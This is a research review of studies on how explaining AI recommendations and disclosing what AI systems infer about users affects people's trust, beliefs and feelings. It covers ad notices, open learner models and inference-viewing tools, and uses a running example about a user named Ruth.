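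Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with nine of those given empty explanations and all ten of those given full ones. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did, against the mother's wishes.

With ten people in each group, a difference of four salads to none could be chance. The participants all had a background in IT, and the lunch for a mother was hypothetical. The app was also a mock-up that calculated nothing, so even the "real" explanations described a process that had not taken place. The experiment shows how people respond to more and less detailed wording, but it provides little evidence about the effects of true explanations.

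A later experiment had a different result. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to use an AI's prediction to help them judge whether a Eurovision song had been a winner or a loser. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave a plausible but unfaithful explanation than when it gave none. Participants tended to go with their own intuitions, which is easier with a pop song than with a calorie target. Ruth knows a lot about her own workload, so an empty explanation may not persuade her that she is overloaded. But she can't know what the software looked at, so a made-up reason could easily mislead her about that.

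### Ads that mention an inference

*Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (Kim, Barasz and John, 2019) is more closely related to inference disclosure. Its first study looked at which uses of personal information people accept in advertising. According to a summary by Digital Content Next, a trade association for publishers, people were more comfortable if a site had collected the information on its own pages, and they were more comfortable with information they had provided themselves than with information the site had inferred.

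The researchers then tested whether telling people how an ad was targeted changed their response to it. The Intercept (2018) reports that in an experiment with 449 people, those told that the advertiser had tracked them across websites were about 24% less interested in buying the product or visiting the advertiser. In a similar experiment, interest was 17% lower among people who read that the ad used "information that we inferred about you". The comparison groups read either that the ad used information they had provided or no explanation at all.

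Because one of those groups also saw a notice, the drop probably came from the mention of an inference, not from the mere presence of an explanation. Disclosure does not have to hurt the advertiser. *Ads That Don't Overstep* (2018), a magazine article by the same researchers, describes a field test in which the line "Recommended based on your clicks on our site" increased clicks on an ad by 11% and revenue from the product by 38%.

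The 17% fall in interest is a loss for the advertiser, but it may benefit the person reading the ad if part of the ad's appeal depended on her not knowing how the company chose it. Such appeal would be suspicious under the hidden-influence test. Alternatively, people may have wanted the product just as much but been annoyed with the company. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because it measured interest and not whether anyone was better off for buying or refusing.

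The notice also told people that the company had inferred something without saying what. "We inferred that you like hiking" might bother people less, and an inference about their emotions might bother them more. The researchers wrote these notices themselves, and audits of real platforms have found that the explanations shown to users are often less complete.

Telling a person what a company has inferred about her can change how she sees herself as well as her opinion of the company. In *An Audience of One* (2016), Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Walker Reczek found that people who believed an ad for an environmentally friendly product had been chosen for them because of their browsing came to see themselves as more environmentally conscious, which made them more likely to want the product. The effect depended on the label being at least plausible. If Ruth reads that she is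 overloaded, she may start to feel overloaded, and her agreement would then be weaker evidence that the assistant had been right.

### Explanations written by language models

Older recommenders explained their suggestions with templates such as "because you watched". A language model can write a fluent, personal reason for any suggestion, whether or not the reason is true.

*From latent factors to language* (2025) describes an attempt to keep such explanations honest by starting from a recommender whose calculations people can inspect. A language model turned the calculations into sentences, and 326 participants rated several versions for transparency, effectiveness, persuasiveness, trust and satisfaction. They liked all the versions, and the ratings differed moderately between them. The paper also describes an earlier study in which people were more willing to act on a recommendation when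 the explanation drew on their history than when it was generic.

These results are encouraging for developers, but the scores for all five qualities came from questionnaires. Tintarev and Masthoff warn that when people rate how helpful an explanation is, they may partly be reporting how much they like it. High scores on all five could therefore reflect a single good impression.

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) addresses persuasive falsehoods more directly, citing earlier evidence that explanations can persuade people even when they are not factual. Some of its explanations come from a model that had no truthful information about the user's preferences or how the recommender worked. Participants imagine choosing a film on a Friday evening, read about three films from a viewing history, and see a recommendation with its explanation. They rate both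 whether they would follow the recommendation and whether the explanation would help them notice a wrong one. Asking both questions is an improvement, because willingness to follow a recommendation is not evidence of a good explanation if people are equally willing when the explanation is invented.

It is also useful to test the effects of information and persuasion separately. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) matches products to participants' stated preferences, then varies the explanation. Some explanations leave out sustainability, some mention it plainly, and others add a persuasive technique, such as saying what most people choose. A similar trial for Ruth's assistant could compare giving no reason, saying "I noticed several late-night edits", and saying "Most people with your workload ask for more time." If only the last one led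 people to send more emails, the developer would know that pressure, not the disclosed evidence, caused the increase.

Language models have also made it practical to explain recommendations with a written profile of the user. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022), by Filip Radlinski, Krisztian Balog and colleagues, proposed that recommenders replace numerical profiles with short texts that people can read and edit. Editable profiles make recommenders scrutable, which one-off explanations usually do not. They also give researchers better measures than approval, such as whether people find the errors in their profiles and whether fixing them improves the recommendations. Tempo, from Sapkota and colleagues, applies the same idea to people's goals, which they can edit.

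For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imaginary AI tools for choosing drug doses and placing students in courses. The paper links 12 kinds of information to 60 actions, some taken inside the software and others outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist or talking to a parent. One doctor, asked what they would do after learning which variables a model used, could only say, "I think I would trust the application more." The interviews do not show how often anyone would take each action, but they suggest that an experiment should define beforehand what a reader should be able to do with a disclosure, then test whether the reader does it.

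### Showing the paths an agent did not take

A person can accept or reject a recommendation. But an agent, meaning an assistant that carries out a task over many steps, has to make assumptions along the way, and the user may see only the result.

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent finds the price for state residents. The teacher checks its steps, sees no mistake and buys the tickets, but has to pay a surcharge at the door because some of her students live out of state. The agent had answered the question correctly, but it had assumed that all her students lived in the state, and its record of steps did not show that a different assumption would change the price.

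They propose showing the user the main alternatives after the agent finishes. They tested this with 48 people who knew some statistics but were not experts. The participants considered two questions: whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether size affects who wins fights between capuchin monkeys. Each question had nine defensible ways to analyse the data, with results that ranged from positive to negative. Each participant saw a single analysis for one question, either the one with the highest result or the one with the lowest. For the other question, the participant saw either all nine analyses or just those with the lowest, middle and highest results.

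Everyone stated a belief before and after seeing the results. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards an extreme result with a standard formula:

weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

Someone who starts at 2, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has a weight of 0.5, because she has moved halfway to the result. The weight averaged 0.28 lower when people saw several analyses, with a plausible range from 0.15 to 0.41. Their final beliefs were also closer to the middle of the nine results.

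People seldom thought of alternatives on their own. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six named a specific change to the analysis. This is a problem for any disclosure that shows what an assistant assumed but relies on the user to think of alternatives.

When shown several analyses, participants spent an average of 138 seconds longer looking at the results and rated both the task and its presentation as more demanding. About two-thirds still preferred this version. Showing three analyses seemed to give most of the benefit of showing nine, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish that showing fewer is better.

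The size of the main effect depends on the comparison. The researchers deliberately chose an extreme result for the single-analysis version, to see whether people would anchor on it. A working agent would often return something nearer the middle, so showing the alternatives would correct less. The researchers also dropped some extreme values that their original plan would have kept. More surprisingly, participants who saw nine competent analyses that disagreed even about the direction of an effect mostly moved to the middle but stayed almost as confident as before.

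Participants in this study chose between statistical methods, and they had no private facts, comparable to the out-of-state student, that made one answer right for them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that alternatives reduce an agent's influence on people's beliefs. The claim that alternatives also help people apply knowledge about their own lives is still mostly an argument from the aquarium example.

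If it holds, though, it offers a way around part of the disclosure problem. The assistant could show Ruth two drafts, one that asks for a later deadline and one that keeps the date and cuts the appendix. She could then choose between them without the assistant deciding whether she is overloaded. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that this approach can personalize a result without modelling the user, which helps when privacy is a concern. The benefit would not justify two extra minutes of reading for a routine email, but it might for a message that could change a contract.

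### Showing an agent's decisions while it works

Waiting until the end is a problem when an early mistake wastes the rest of the work. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested Sidecar, a chat panel that reads the main agent's progress and shows its assumptions while the agent is still running. Sidecar's "decision" cards list choices the agent made that the user never specified, such as the formula an app uses to calculate how many dishes a dinner needs. Each card links to the code or other evidence behind it. Other cards, called "explore" cards, suggest new directions. Sidecar cannot change the agent's work, so the user has to pass on any instructions herself.

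Sixteen employees of a large technology company used agents to make either short videos or simple web apps. Each spent about 15 minutes on a task with Sidecar and another 15 on a similar task without it, in varying order. With Sidecar, they spent 13% of their waiting time away from the agent's browser tab, compared with 35% without it. They also felt more involved and were more likely to say they had considered alternatives they would not have thought of alone.

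The results for disclosure itself are weaker. The typical rating for "I noticed choices the AI made that I had not asked for" was 6 out of 7 with Sidecar and 5 without, a difference that chance could explain. Chance could also explain the difference in how well people felt they understood what the agent was doing. However, six participants described discovering an unwanted decision while they could still act on it. One realized from the cards that the agent was building the wrong game, and intervened. Without Sidecar, the same participant had understood what the agent was making only when the finished screen appeared.

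With 16 people, a modest improvement would be hard to detect, so the ratings may have missed one that came out in the interviews. It is also unclear how much the cards contributed, because participants got them together with the chat. The rise in involvement might have come mainly from being able to discuss the work.

The drawback is clearer, as typical ratings of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. Some of the extra effort was welcome, because people were thinking about their project instead of checking their phones. But they also had to work out what each card meant and how it related to the agent's progress, and suggestions about steps too far ahead were especially tiring. The right level of detail also varied. A designer with no coding background did not care which algorithm the agent had chosen, because she was glad to leave that to the agent, but she would have liked to know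 where it got its spacing and fonts.

An hour in a laboratory is too short to tell whether people would keep reading the cards. Five participants said they were interested partly because of the novelty, and none of them had to use the app or video afterwards. With more time, people might learn the interface and find it less effort, or they might start ignoring the cards first. During the sessions, people opened 40% of the suggestions, dismissed fewer than 5%, and left most of the rest untouched.

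Sidecar's cards show decisions about the task, but Sidecar also makes an inference about its user that no card shows. A small language model infers from her prompts whether she is exploring ideas or narrowing them down, and the software uses this inference to choose the mix of cards. Pu and colleagues recognize the problem when discussing future versions that would learn what each person wants to see. A user might ignore Sidecar only because she is busy, and if it quietly showed her less as a result, she would have no way to object. They suggest presenting such changes as proposals that the user can accept or decline.

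## Experiments on telling people what a system infers about their minds

People who thought an ad for a green product reflected their browsing came to see themselves as more environmentally conscious, and something similar could happen with feelings. If Ruth reads "you seem overloaded", she may learn something true that she had been too busy to notice, but the sentence could also make her feel worse. Experiments on disclosing mental-state inferences have to separate these two effects, and few do so completely.

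### An agent that pauses and asks

Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026), in *Why This and Not That?*, studied a chatbot that helps people think through big decisions, such as whether to quit a job or get a pet. The chatbot sorts a person's thoughts into three categories: internal (feelings and values), external (practical limits and other people's opinions) and experiential (past experience). Each category's score is the number of distinct thoughts in it plus the number of times the person elaborated on them.

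Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to leave her job. She has written eight thoughts about her feelings with six elaborations, three about money with one elaboration, and two about earlier jobs with none. Her scores are 14, 4 and 2. The original chatbot would assume that she had explored her feelings enough and, without asking her, steer her towards her earlier jobs, the topic with the lowest score.

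The researchers made the chatbot stop whenever it was about to change direction. It described the pattern it had detected and asked whether the user recognised it, why it might exist, and what she wanted to explore next. It never revealed its own interpretation or the direction it would have chosen.

The 62 participants, who were all facing a real decision, went through 232 of these pauses and recognised the pattern in 89.2% of them. The pattern was little more than a count of what people had written, so this figure does not measure how often the chatbot's inferences were right. Everyone accepted the simple observation that one category had received more attention than the others. In all 25 cases where participants did not recognise the pattern, the chatbot had made a more interpretive remark, that they kept returning to one category when it had asked about another.

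People explained the patterns in nine different ways:

| Kind of explanation | Share of pauses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate priority | 27.6% | "My personal experience is most important" |
| Diagnosis of one's own tendency | 19.8% | "because I worry about their perception of me" |
| An emotion, named without analysis | 13.8% | "Guilt" |
| The nature of the decision | 11.2% | "Out of necessity, to pay bills" |
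| A habitual way of thinking | 8.6% | "just the way I am" |
| No reason the person could name | 6.9% | "I really don't know why" |
| The conversation itself | 6.5% | "The chatbot guided me there" |
| The pattern is wrong | 3.9% | "I was focusing on experiences, not feelings" |
| More about the decision, no explanation | 1.7% | "I have started a business before" |

The chatbot's readings were much the same for 19 pauses, with feelings ahead by about 10 points, but people gave eight of these nine kinds of explanation for them. The original chatbot would have treated all 19 pauses the same way.

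The exact number depends on how one researcher sorted the answers. Four language models re-sorted them and agreed with the researcher only moderately (kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, ranged from 0.42 to 0.50). But even if some categories are merged, people had several different reasons for the same pattern.

Participants chose the direction the chatbot had planned in only 45.3% of the pauses. When the conversation continued, 74.4% of choices moved away from the dominant category, and Tarvirdians and colleagues conclude that seeing the pattern influenced whether people broadened their thinking. The figure is weak support for that, because someone choosing at random among the three categories would have moved away from the dominant one about two-thirds of the time. The study also had no comparison group whose chatbot steered silently, so it cannot show whether pausing changed what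 people explored or improved their thinking.

The explanations are self-reports too, and someone asked to explain a pattern may make up a reason, as Nisbett and Wilson's stocking shoppers did. Even so, people usually accepted the chatbot's observation and then, more than half the time, chose something different from what it had planned.

### Belief in a meter that measured nothing

The chatbot did not tell users its interpretation, so they could not be persuaded by it. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) tested what happens when a system does show people its conclusion. They asked 12 people to write about three events that had recently affected them emotionally. As they typed, an on-screen gauge called the E-meter moved, and the page described it as the output of an algorithm that assessed how positive or negative their writing was. In reality, the gauge moved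 at random after each word of more than four letters, with a slight drift towards positive or negative that was unrelated to the text.

The median rating of the meter's accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Several people had tested it. One saw the needle rise after typing "father" and "trust" and concluded that the algorithm counted both words as good. Others made excuses for it, such as "I did not give it enough to work with". A few seemed to think that it had detected feelings their words didn't express. One participant thought the text itself was close to neutral, but found the meter's very negative reading reasonable because the week had been emotionally challenging.

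Twelve people are too few for the median to mean much, and the first four used versions that the researchers were still adjusting. A meter that drifts one way or the other will match a clearly happy or sad text about half the time by chance, so some participants had a fair reason to call it accurate. The excuses are harder to dismiss, because these people adjusted their accounts of their own moods to fit the number even though they knew more about those moods than any algorithm could.

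Springer and colleagues describe similar deference to KnowMe, a program that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts. Users could correct its conclusions but hesitated to, even when they disagreed. An edit button might therefore do less to help Ruth contest inferences than a designer would expect.

### Showing how the meter works

One remedy might be to show people how the system reached its conclusion. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) tested this with a working E-meter, which scored 600 words by how strongly they had predicted mood in earlier users' diaries. The meter was not very accurate, with readings off by an average of about 16 points out of 100. Forty-one people wrote about an emotional experience. Some saw only the gauge, while others also saw each word coloured by its score, a simple form of evidence link.

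Participants rated how positive their writing was and how positive the meter had judged it to be. The gap between the two measured how far the meter had missed. The researchers' regression equation predicts these ratings of the meter's accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Gap | Gauge only | Gauge and coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

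The colours lowered people's confidence when the meter was about right and raised it when the meter was wrong. When the meter was about right, the colours exposed mistakes, such as a positive score for "thrilled" in "I was not thrilled". When it was wrong, the colours reassured people that the system was at least doing something sensible.

Some of the lost confidence was deserved, because a method that ignores "not" is poor even when its total comes out right. It is more worrying that learning how the meter worked seems to have made people pay less attention to whether it was right about them. Among people who saw only the gauge, perceived accuracy fell consistently as the gap grew (a correlation of −0.90), but among those who saw the colours the correlation was only −0.18 and not statistically significant. The groups were small, so the true difference could be much smaller.

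In *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), 74 people used both versions. Beforehand, they expected the coloured version to be slightly more accurate, but afterwards they split evenly over which they would rather use again. Some found the colours distracting. About a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge thought it took the whole passage into account, although both versions used the same word-by-word model.

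Springer and Whittaker suggest starting with simple feedback, which hides small errors, and adding detail later. This may help people form a rough idea of how a system works. But Ruth needs to see the errors to decide whether to correct the inference "overloaded", and a design that hides them may lead her to trust the system more than she should.

### When feedback changes the feeling

There is evidence that a reading can change people's feelings as well as their beliefs. In *Cognitive Effects of False Heart-Rate Feedback* (1966), the psychologist Stuart Valins played male students sounds that they took for their own heartbeats while they looked at pictures of women. The students rated a picture as more attractive if the false heartbeat had changed speed while they looked at it.

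In *EmotionCheck* (2016), Jean Costa and colleagues used the same idea to reduce anxiety. They built a wristband that pulsed like a slow heartbeat, regardless of the wearer's actual heart rate, and tested it with 67 people. Those who received the false slow heartbeat stayed less anxious than people in the control group and the other conditions.

A pulse on the wrist could also affect the body directly, whatever the wearer believes about it. In two studies, Wang, Zhang and Macdonald found that a fast artificial heartbeat, delivered by vibration or sound, could increase anxiety and the wearer's own heart rate. The review *Wearables in ADHD* describes a trial of another pulsing wristband with 49 young adults. Over eight weeks, anxiety fell about as much with a fixed vibration as with one linked to the wearer's heart rate. The link to heart rate may not have mattered, or both groups may have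 improved for reasons unrelated to the device.

An assistant would disclose its inference in words, so a more relevant experiment is *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), by Victoria Hollis and colleagues. They gave 64 people feedback based on their skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. The researchers told one group the signal showed when they were "alert and engaged", told another it showed when they were "stressed", and gave a third no interpretation. These labels significantly changed how people judged their own emotions, even though participants reported ways of testing the system. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the sensor had special access to their feelings.

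This is a suggestion effect, in which telling people what they feel changes what they feel, or at least what they report. Skin conductance rises with both excitement and stress, so the signal fit either label. An assistant's evidence is often just as ambiguous. Ruth's midnight edits would fit "you are absorbed in this report" about as well as "you are overloaded".

Other ways of framing feedback seem to matter less. For her doctoral thesis, *On Being 'Fitter, Happier, and More Productive'* (2018), Hollis gave people a wristband that vibrated during an exam and told them the vibrations indicated stress. Some read that the system was meant to reduce stress, and others that it was meant to give them accurate self-knowledge. Based on earlier research, Hollis expected the goal of reducing stress to backfire, but she found no significant differences in well-being between groups in this study or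 in a 21-day study of mood tracking. Because every group in the exam study received the vibrations, the study does not show whether the feedback itself raised stress.

*MoodWings* (2013), by Diana MacLean and colleagues, compared people with and without feedback from a wearable mechanical butterfly that moved its wings to reflect the wearer's stress. People performed better on a driving task with the butterfly, but they were also more stressed.

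Feedback may be more helpful if people can do something about the state it reveals. *Examining the effect of a wearable, anxiety detection technology* describes a pilot randomised trial with autistic children, who may have trouble noticing their own anxiety. During stressful laboratory tasks, children who used a device that detected their anxiety were more likely than the control group to start calming strategies, and their heart rates rose less. The device alerted them to anxiety they might otherwise have missed, when they could act on it. Ruth may already know that she is tired, in which case telling her so would help less than offering to take something off her list.

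### Why a user's agreement is weak evidence

Suppose the assistant asks Ruth, "You seem overloaded. Is that right?" and she clicks "yes". Her answer is good evidence only if people who are not overloaded would usually click "no".

Before she answers, the assistant's estimate is 0.78. Suppose that 90% of overloaded users would agree with the message, and so would 30% of the others. By Bayes's rule, the probability that she is overloaded after a "yes" is:

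(0.78 × 0.9) / (0.78 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.3) ≈ 0.91

If the message is suggestive enough that 60% of the users it is wrong about still agree, a "yes" raises the estimate only from 0.78 to 0.84. If 90% of them agree, the estimate stays at 0.78 and the assistant learns nothing. These rates are invented, but the experiments suggest that false agreement could be common. With false agreement at 60%, a "no" would be more informative than a "yes", lowering the estimate from 0.78 to about 0.47.

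Ruth might agree because she assumes the software knows best, or because the message itself made her feel overloaded. If the assistant adds every "yes" to its user model as confirmation, it will become more confident without becoming more accurate.

The simplest remedy is for the assistant to ask Ruth about her workload before telling her its estimate. "How is your workload this week?" gives her no answer to copy, and the assistant can reveal its estimate after she replies. It could also follow the approach of Tarvirdians and colleagues' chatbot by showing her the late edits and then asking what she makes of them. That may still prompt her to find a problem, but without suggesting a particular one.

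A developer could run an experiment to measure the suggestion effect. With the consent of a test group, it could tell a random half of the users that their pattern of edits suggests they are "absorbed", and tell the other half that the same pattern suggests they are "overloaded". If 80% of each half agreed, the developer would know not to treat agreement as a measure of accuracy.

### Visible thinking in conversations about personal problems

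Feeling understood can be misleading in the same way. Many chatbots now display "thinking" before they answer, including when people ask for help with personal problems. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had brought up difficult feelings. Before each reply, one group saw a five-second statement about the chatbot's aim to be supportive and empathetic, another saw one about its aim to rely on expert knowledge, and a third saw no statement. The researchers used the same prompt to generate advice for everyone.

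People who saw the supportive statements rated the chatbot's emotional responsiveness at 49 out of 100, compared with 35 for those who saw none. The expert statements raised ratings of understanding and trust from 62 to 72. The groups did not differ significantly in how competent or respectful they found the chatbot, or in how much they wanted to use it again.

The five-second wait may explain some of this, because the third group had no wait and several participants in the other groups took the pause as a sign of effort. But people who saw the expert statements also waited, and they rated the chatbot's emotional responsiveness at only 39, so the wording mattered too.

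The statements described the chatbot's values and sometimes repeated feelings the user had mentioned, but the researchers had not asked for inferences about what the user had left unsaid. A separate prompt produced the statements, so they were not a record of how the chatbot arrived at its advice. They still made the chatbot seem more empathetic or more trustworthy. If Ruth's assistant introduced its draft with a warm paragraph about her difficult week, she might feel understood even if the assistant had completely misread her week.

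Warmth also had drawbacks. Some participants found the supportive statements "patronizing" or "inauthentic", and others were disappointed by the ordinary advice that followed. One person who wanted help with a habit saw no need for deep emotional support. Participants rated the chatbot, so the ratings do not show whether the statements made anyone feel better or helped them deal with the problem.

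### Open learner models

Education has a longer record of showing people inferences about their minds, though usually about their knowledge rather than their mood. A tutoring program estimates which skills a student has mastered to choose suitable problems. An open learner model shows the student those estimates, often as a row of bars.

A common way to make the estimates is called knowledge tracing. Suppose that a tutor puts the chance that a pupil can solve equations with brackets at 50%. It assumes that a pupil who has the skill will slip up 10% of the time, and that one who lacks it will guess correctly 20% of the time. After a correct answer, the estimate rises to:

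(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

Susan Bull and Judy Kay's *Student Models that Invite the Learner In* (2007) sets out a framework for teaching systems that let students see the system's model of their knowledge. Some let students only look at the model, while others let them edit it or negotiate over it. Bull and Helen Pain had already built a negotiable one, Mr Collins, which they described in *Did I Say What I Think I Said, and Do You Agree with Me?* (1995). It taught students where to put pronouns in Portuguese, and recorded the student's confidence in her own knowledge separately from its estimate of that knowledge. If the two differed, the student could ask the program to justify its estimate, argue with it, or answer a test question to prove her point.

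Kerly and Bull reported in *Children's Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models* (2008) that primary-school pupils' assessments of themselves moved closer to the system's, especially when the pupils could discuss the differences with a chatbot. This could mean that the pupils came to know themselves better, but agreement alone doesn't show that, because their assessments would also move closer if they were just accepting what the system suggested.

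A separate test of what students have learned is better evidence. Yanjin Long and Vincent Aleven used one in *Enhancing Learning Outcomes through Self-Regulated Learning Support with an Open Learner Model* (2017), which reports two classroom experiments with 302 students learning to solve equations. The tutoring software asked students to assess their own skills before it showed them bars with its updated estimates of those skills, so the updated bars could not influence their answers.

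In the smaller experiment, pupils with the open model learned more than those without it. The larger experiment did not find this overall benefit, and the open model helped only when pupils also shared control with the tutor over which problems to do next. The benefit may therefore depend on giving pupils a decision they can use the information to make, but one positive result and one partial one do not firmly establish this.

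These results apply only partly to Ruth. A pupil who disagrees with the tutor can solve another equation, but no similar test would settle whether Ruth is overloaded. Showing the pupil a low bar for algebra is also unlikely to make him instantly worse at it, though it might discourage him.

Kay's approach to scrutable user models does not need a decisive test. In *Stereotypes, Student Models and Scrutability* (2000), she argued that users should be able to see what a model contains and how its conclusions were derived. Her software stored the evidence for each belief, including what users said about themselves, and let each application weigh it in its own way. Under this approach, Ruth's user model would store her statement "I'm working late by choice" alongside the midnight edits, and she could check which the assistant was relying on.

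## Prototype and interview studies of people seeing inferences about themselves

Other prototypes show people much broader conclusions about themselves than an open learner model does. The software infers these from their browsing, chats or screen activity, and researchers ask people what they think of them. Most of these studies are small and have no comparison group, so they can't establish whether disclosure leaves people better off. They are more useful for learning which inferences bother people and what people find missing from the explanations.

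### From advertising labels to sentences about a person

Much of the early work concerned online advertising. Dolin, Weinshel and colleagues (2018), in *Unpacking Perceptions of Data-Driven Inferences Underlying Online Targeting and Personalization*, asked people about interests that a company might infer from their behaviour online. Their feelings about an inference depended on how sensitive the topic was and whether it really interested them.

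A year later, Helma Torkamaan, Catalin-Mihai Barbu and Jürgen Ziegler studied creepy recommendations for films, hotels and health in *How Can They Know That?* (2019). Creepiness varied with a recommendation's accuracy and with its "causal ambiguity", meaning that people cannot tell why the system made it. Ruth's draft comes with no reason, so the finding is some evidence for giving her one.

A reason helps Ruth only if she can connect it with something she did. In *I Have a Narrow Thought Process*, Rader, Hautea and Munasinghe (2020) studied how people react to the kinds of inference that platforms such as Facebook and Google make about them. Participants could relate the inferences to themselves only by remembering their own past behaviour. If Ruth has forgotten that she saved a file at 00:40, the inference "overloaded" may look baseless to her until an evidence link shows her the edit.

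In *Who Am I?* (2021), Natã Barbosa and colleagues describe a two-week trial in which 25 people saw software add new inferences to their profiles, based on their browsing and their activities in the physical world. Participants became better at anticipating which actions would lead to which ads. But they expected the software to detect on its own when an inference was wrong, out of date or off limits, which such systems generally don't do. People who expect this may leave mistakes uncorrected.

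Disclosure can also make people less willing to share. In *I Know Even If You Don't Tell Me* (2024), Sumit Asthana and colleagues asked 877 people questions about themselves in exchange for recommendations of public art. Participants learned what an AI had inferred from their answers and decided what the system could use. They were more restrictive about sensitive or incorrect inferences and the answers that had led to them. Ruth might likewise respond to "you seem overloaded" by cutting off the assistant's access to her calendar. The provider would lose data, but disclosure is supposed to allow such choices.

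Other inferences reassure people because they are bland. Farke, Balash and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?*, had participants label their own online activities with advertising interests, then showed them the interests Google had assigned. Most participants found Google's labels at least somewhat accurate, but many thought they were too generic to worry about, and their concern about data collection fell. A label such as "travel" looks harmless on its own, but hundreds of labels together can reveal a lot more. Concern may therefore fall after disclosure only because the disclosure was too vague to worry anyone.

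A language model can describe someone in a specific sentence instead of a label, even from text that seems to contain nothing personal. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that a casual mention of weekend activities or a favourite restaurant may let a model guess someone's age, location or job. It found that people struggle to anticipate such inferences and to rewrite text to prevent them.

### Eighteen people and their ChatGPT histories

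Monteiro and colleagues built a tool called the Reflective Layer, which shows people what a language model could infer from their own ChatGPT conversations. It uses the method of a general user model and links each inference to the messages behind it. To keep the wait short, it read at most 100 recent conversations per person and up to four of the user's messages from each. On average, it produced about 411 inferences per person from 208 messages. A language model also gave each inference a sensitivity score based on the kind of information, the social setting, whether the user would expect the inference, and what harm it could do.

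Eighteen regular ChatGPT users explored their results for about 15 minutes, then each rated 12 inferences on five-point scales. In each of six categories, such as relationships and goals, participants picked one inference that stood out to them, and the tool added the most sensitive of the rest. One person had only 11 to rate, so participants rated 215 inferences in total.

On average, participants were comfortable with the system making these inferences (3.97 out of 5). Afterwards, they reported feeling far more interested (4.33) than upset (1.67) or afraid (1.72). One compared the tool to a journal because it revealed patterns that would have been hard to spot in the chats. Still, 14 of the 18 gave at least one inference a comfort rating of 1 or 2. One woman read an inference about her perseverance during a period of caregiving and intensive coursework. It brought back memories of that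 time, and she was taken aback by how much she had shared with OpenAI.

The average is therefore a poor guide to how people would experience such disclosures. Someone who doesn't mind eleven inferences may still be upset by the twelfth. The 215 inferences were also an unusual selection, as participants and the tool picked them from almost 7,400 for standing out or seeming sensitive. People who dread this sort of tool would probably not have volunteered to upload their chats to it.

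### Three ways an inference can go wrong

Participants judged 77% of the inferences accurate, about the same share as in Shaikh and colleagues' tests of general user models. Monteiro and colleagues distinguish three kinds of problem:

| Problem | What the ratings looked like | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | Inaccurate and uncomfortable | 22 | The tool treated a detail from a job advertisement as a fact about the applicant who had pasted it in |
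| Exposure | Accurate but uncomfortable | 15 | An inference about someone's legal records that related to gender identity |
| Overstep | Accurate, but not worth the system knowing | 23 | An inference about a woman's planning habits, which she saw no reason for the system to have |

One inference can be both an exposure and an overstep, so the numbers shouldn't be added together, but they do allow a rough comparison. If "inaccurate" means a rating of 1 or 2, about 65% of the roughly 34 inaccurate inferences made people uncomfortable, compared with 9% of the 166 accurate ones, so much of the discomfort in this study came from ordinary mistakes.

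Many of those mistakes occurred because the tool treated what people had typed for a particular task as a description of them. One participant had brainstormed ideas for a class called "acting for business", and the tool inferred an interest in acting. Another had asked for something once, and the tool described it as a habit of hers. Sometimes the messages came from someone else who used the same account. Ruth's assistant could make a similar mistake if a colleague edited her report at midnight while logged in as her.

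Participants thought that even accurate inferences could overstep, and 17 of the 18 identified at least one case. The most common reason was that the inference belonged to a different part of their lives. One participant gave the example of someone who uses ChatGPT mainly for work but mentions a family matter once, and saw no need for the system to remember anything about family or emotions. This is close to what Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity predicts.

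A false inference should be corrected or withdrawn. A true one needs no correction, but the person may want the system to keep it without sharing it, or to drop it once the task is over. A page with only a "delete" button would serve some of these wishes badly.

### When an inference felt creepy

Monteiro and colleagues call an inference "creepy" if a participant rated it as both intrusive (it felt like a violation of personal boundaries) and surprising (the participant hadn't expected the system to make it).

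| Rating of the inference | Number | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |
| Intrusive but expected | 12 | 3.17 |
| Lowest on both | 82 | 4.82 |

People objected to the system having information that felt intrusive, but if the inference was also surprising, they wanted to know how the system could have made it. Fifteen of the 18 participants raised this concern. One woman read that she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but it had never occurred to her that the system could draw it from her earlier conversations.

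Participants used the links to their messages to tell whether the tool had misread a message or made something up, and to decide what to correct. If Ruth reads only "you seem overloaded", she has to guess what the assistant based that on, and she may imagine more intrusive monitoring than the log of file edits it used.

### Who uses the inference, and for what

Comfort fell sharply when participants imagined somebody other than the chatbot's provider using an inference:

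| Kind of inference | The AI platform, to improve later conversations | Advertisers, to choose ads | Third-party tools, to personalize actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

Participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the platform and got something in return, but had no such arrangement with the other companies. Even the nine who reported high concern about privacy averaged 3.56 for use by the platform.

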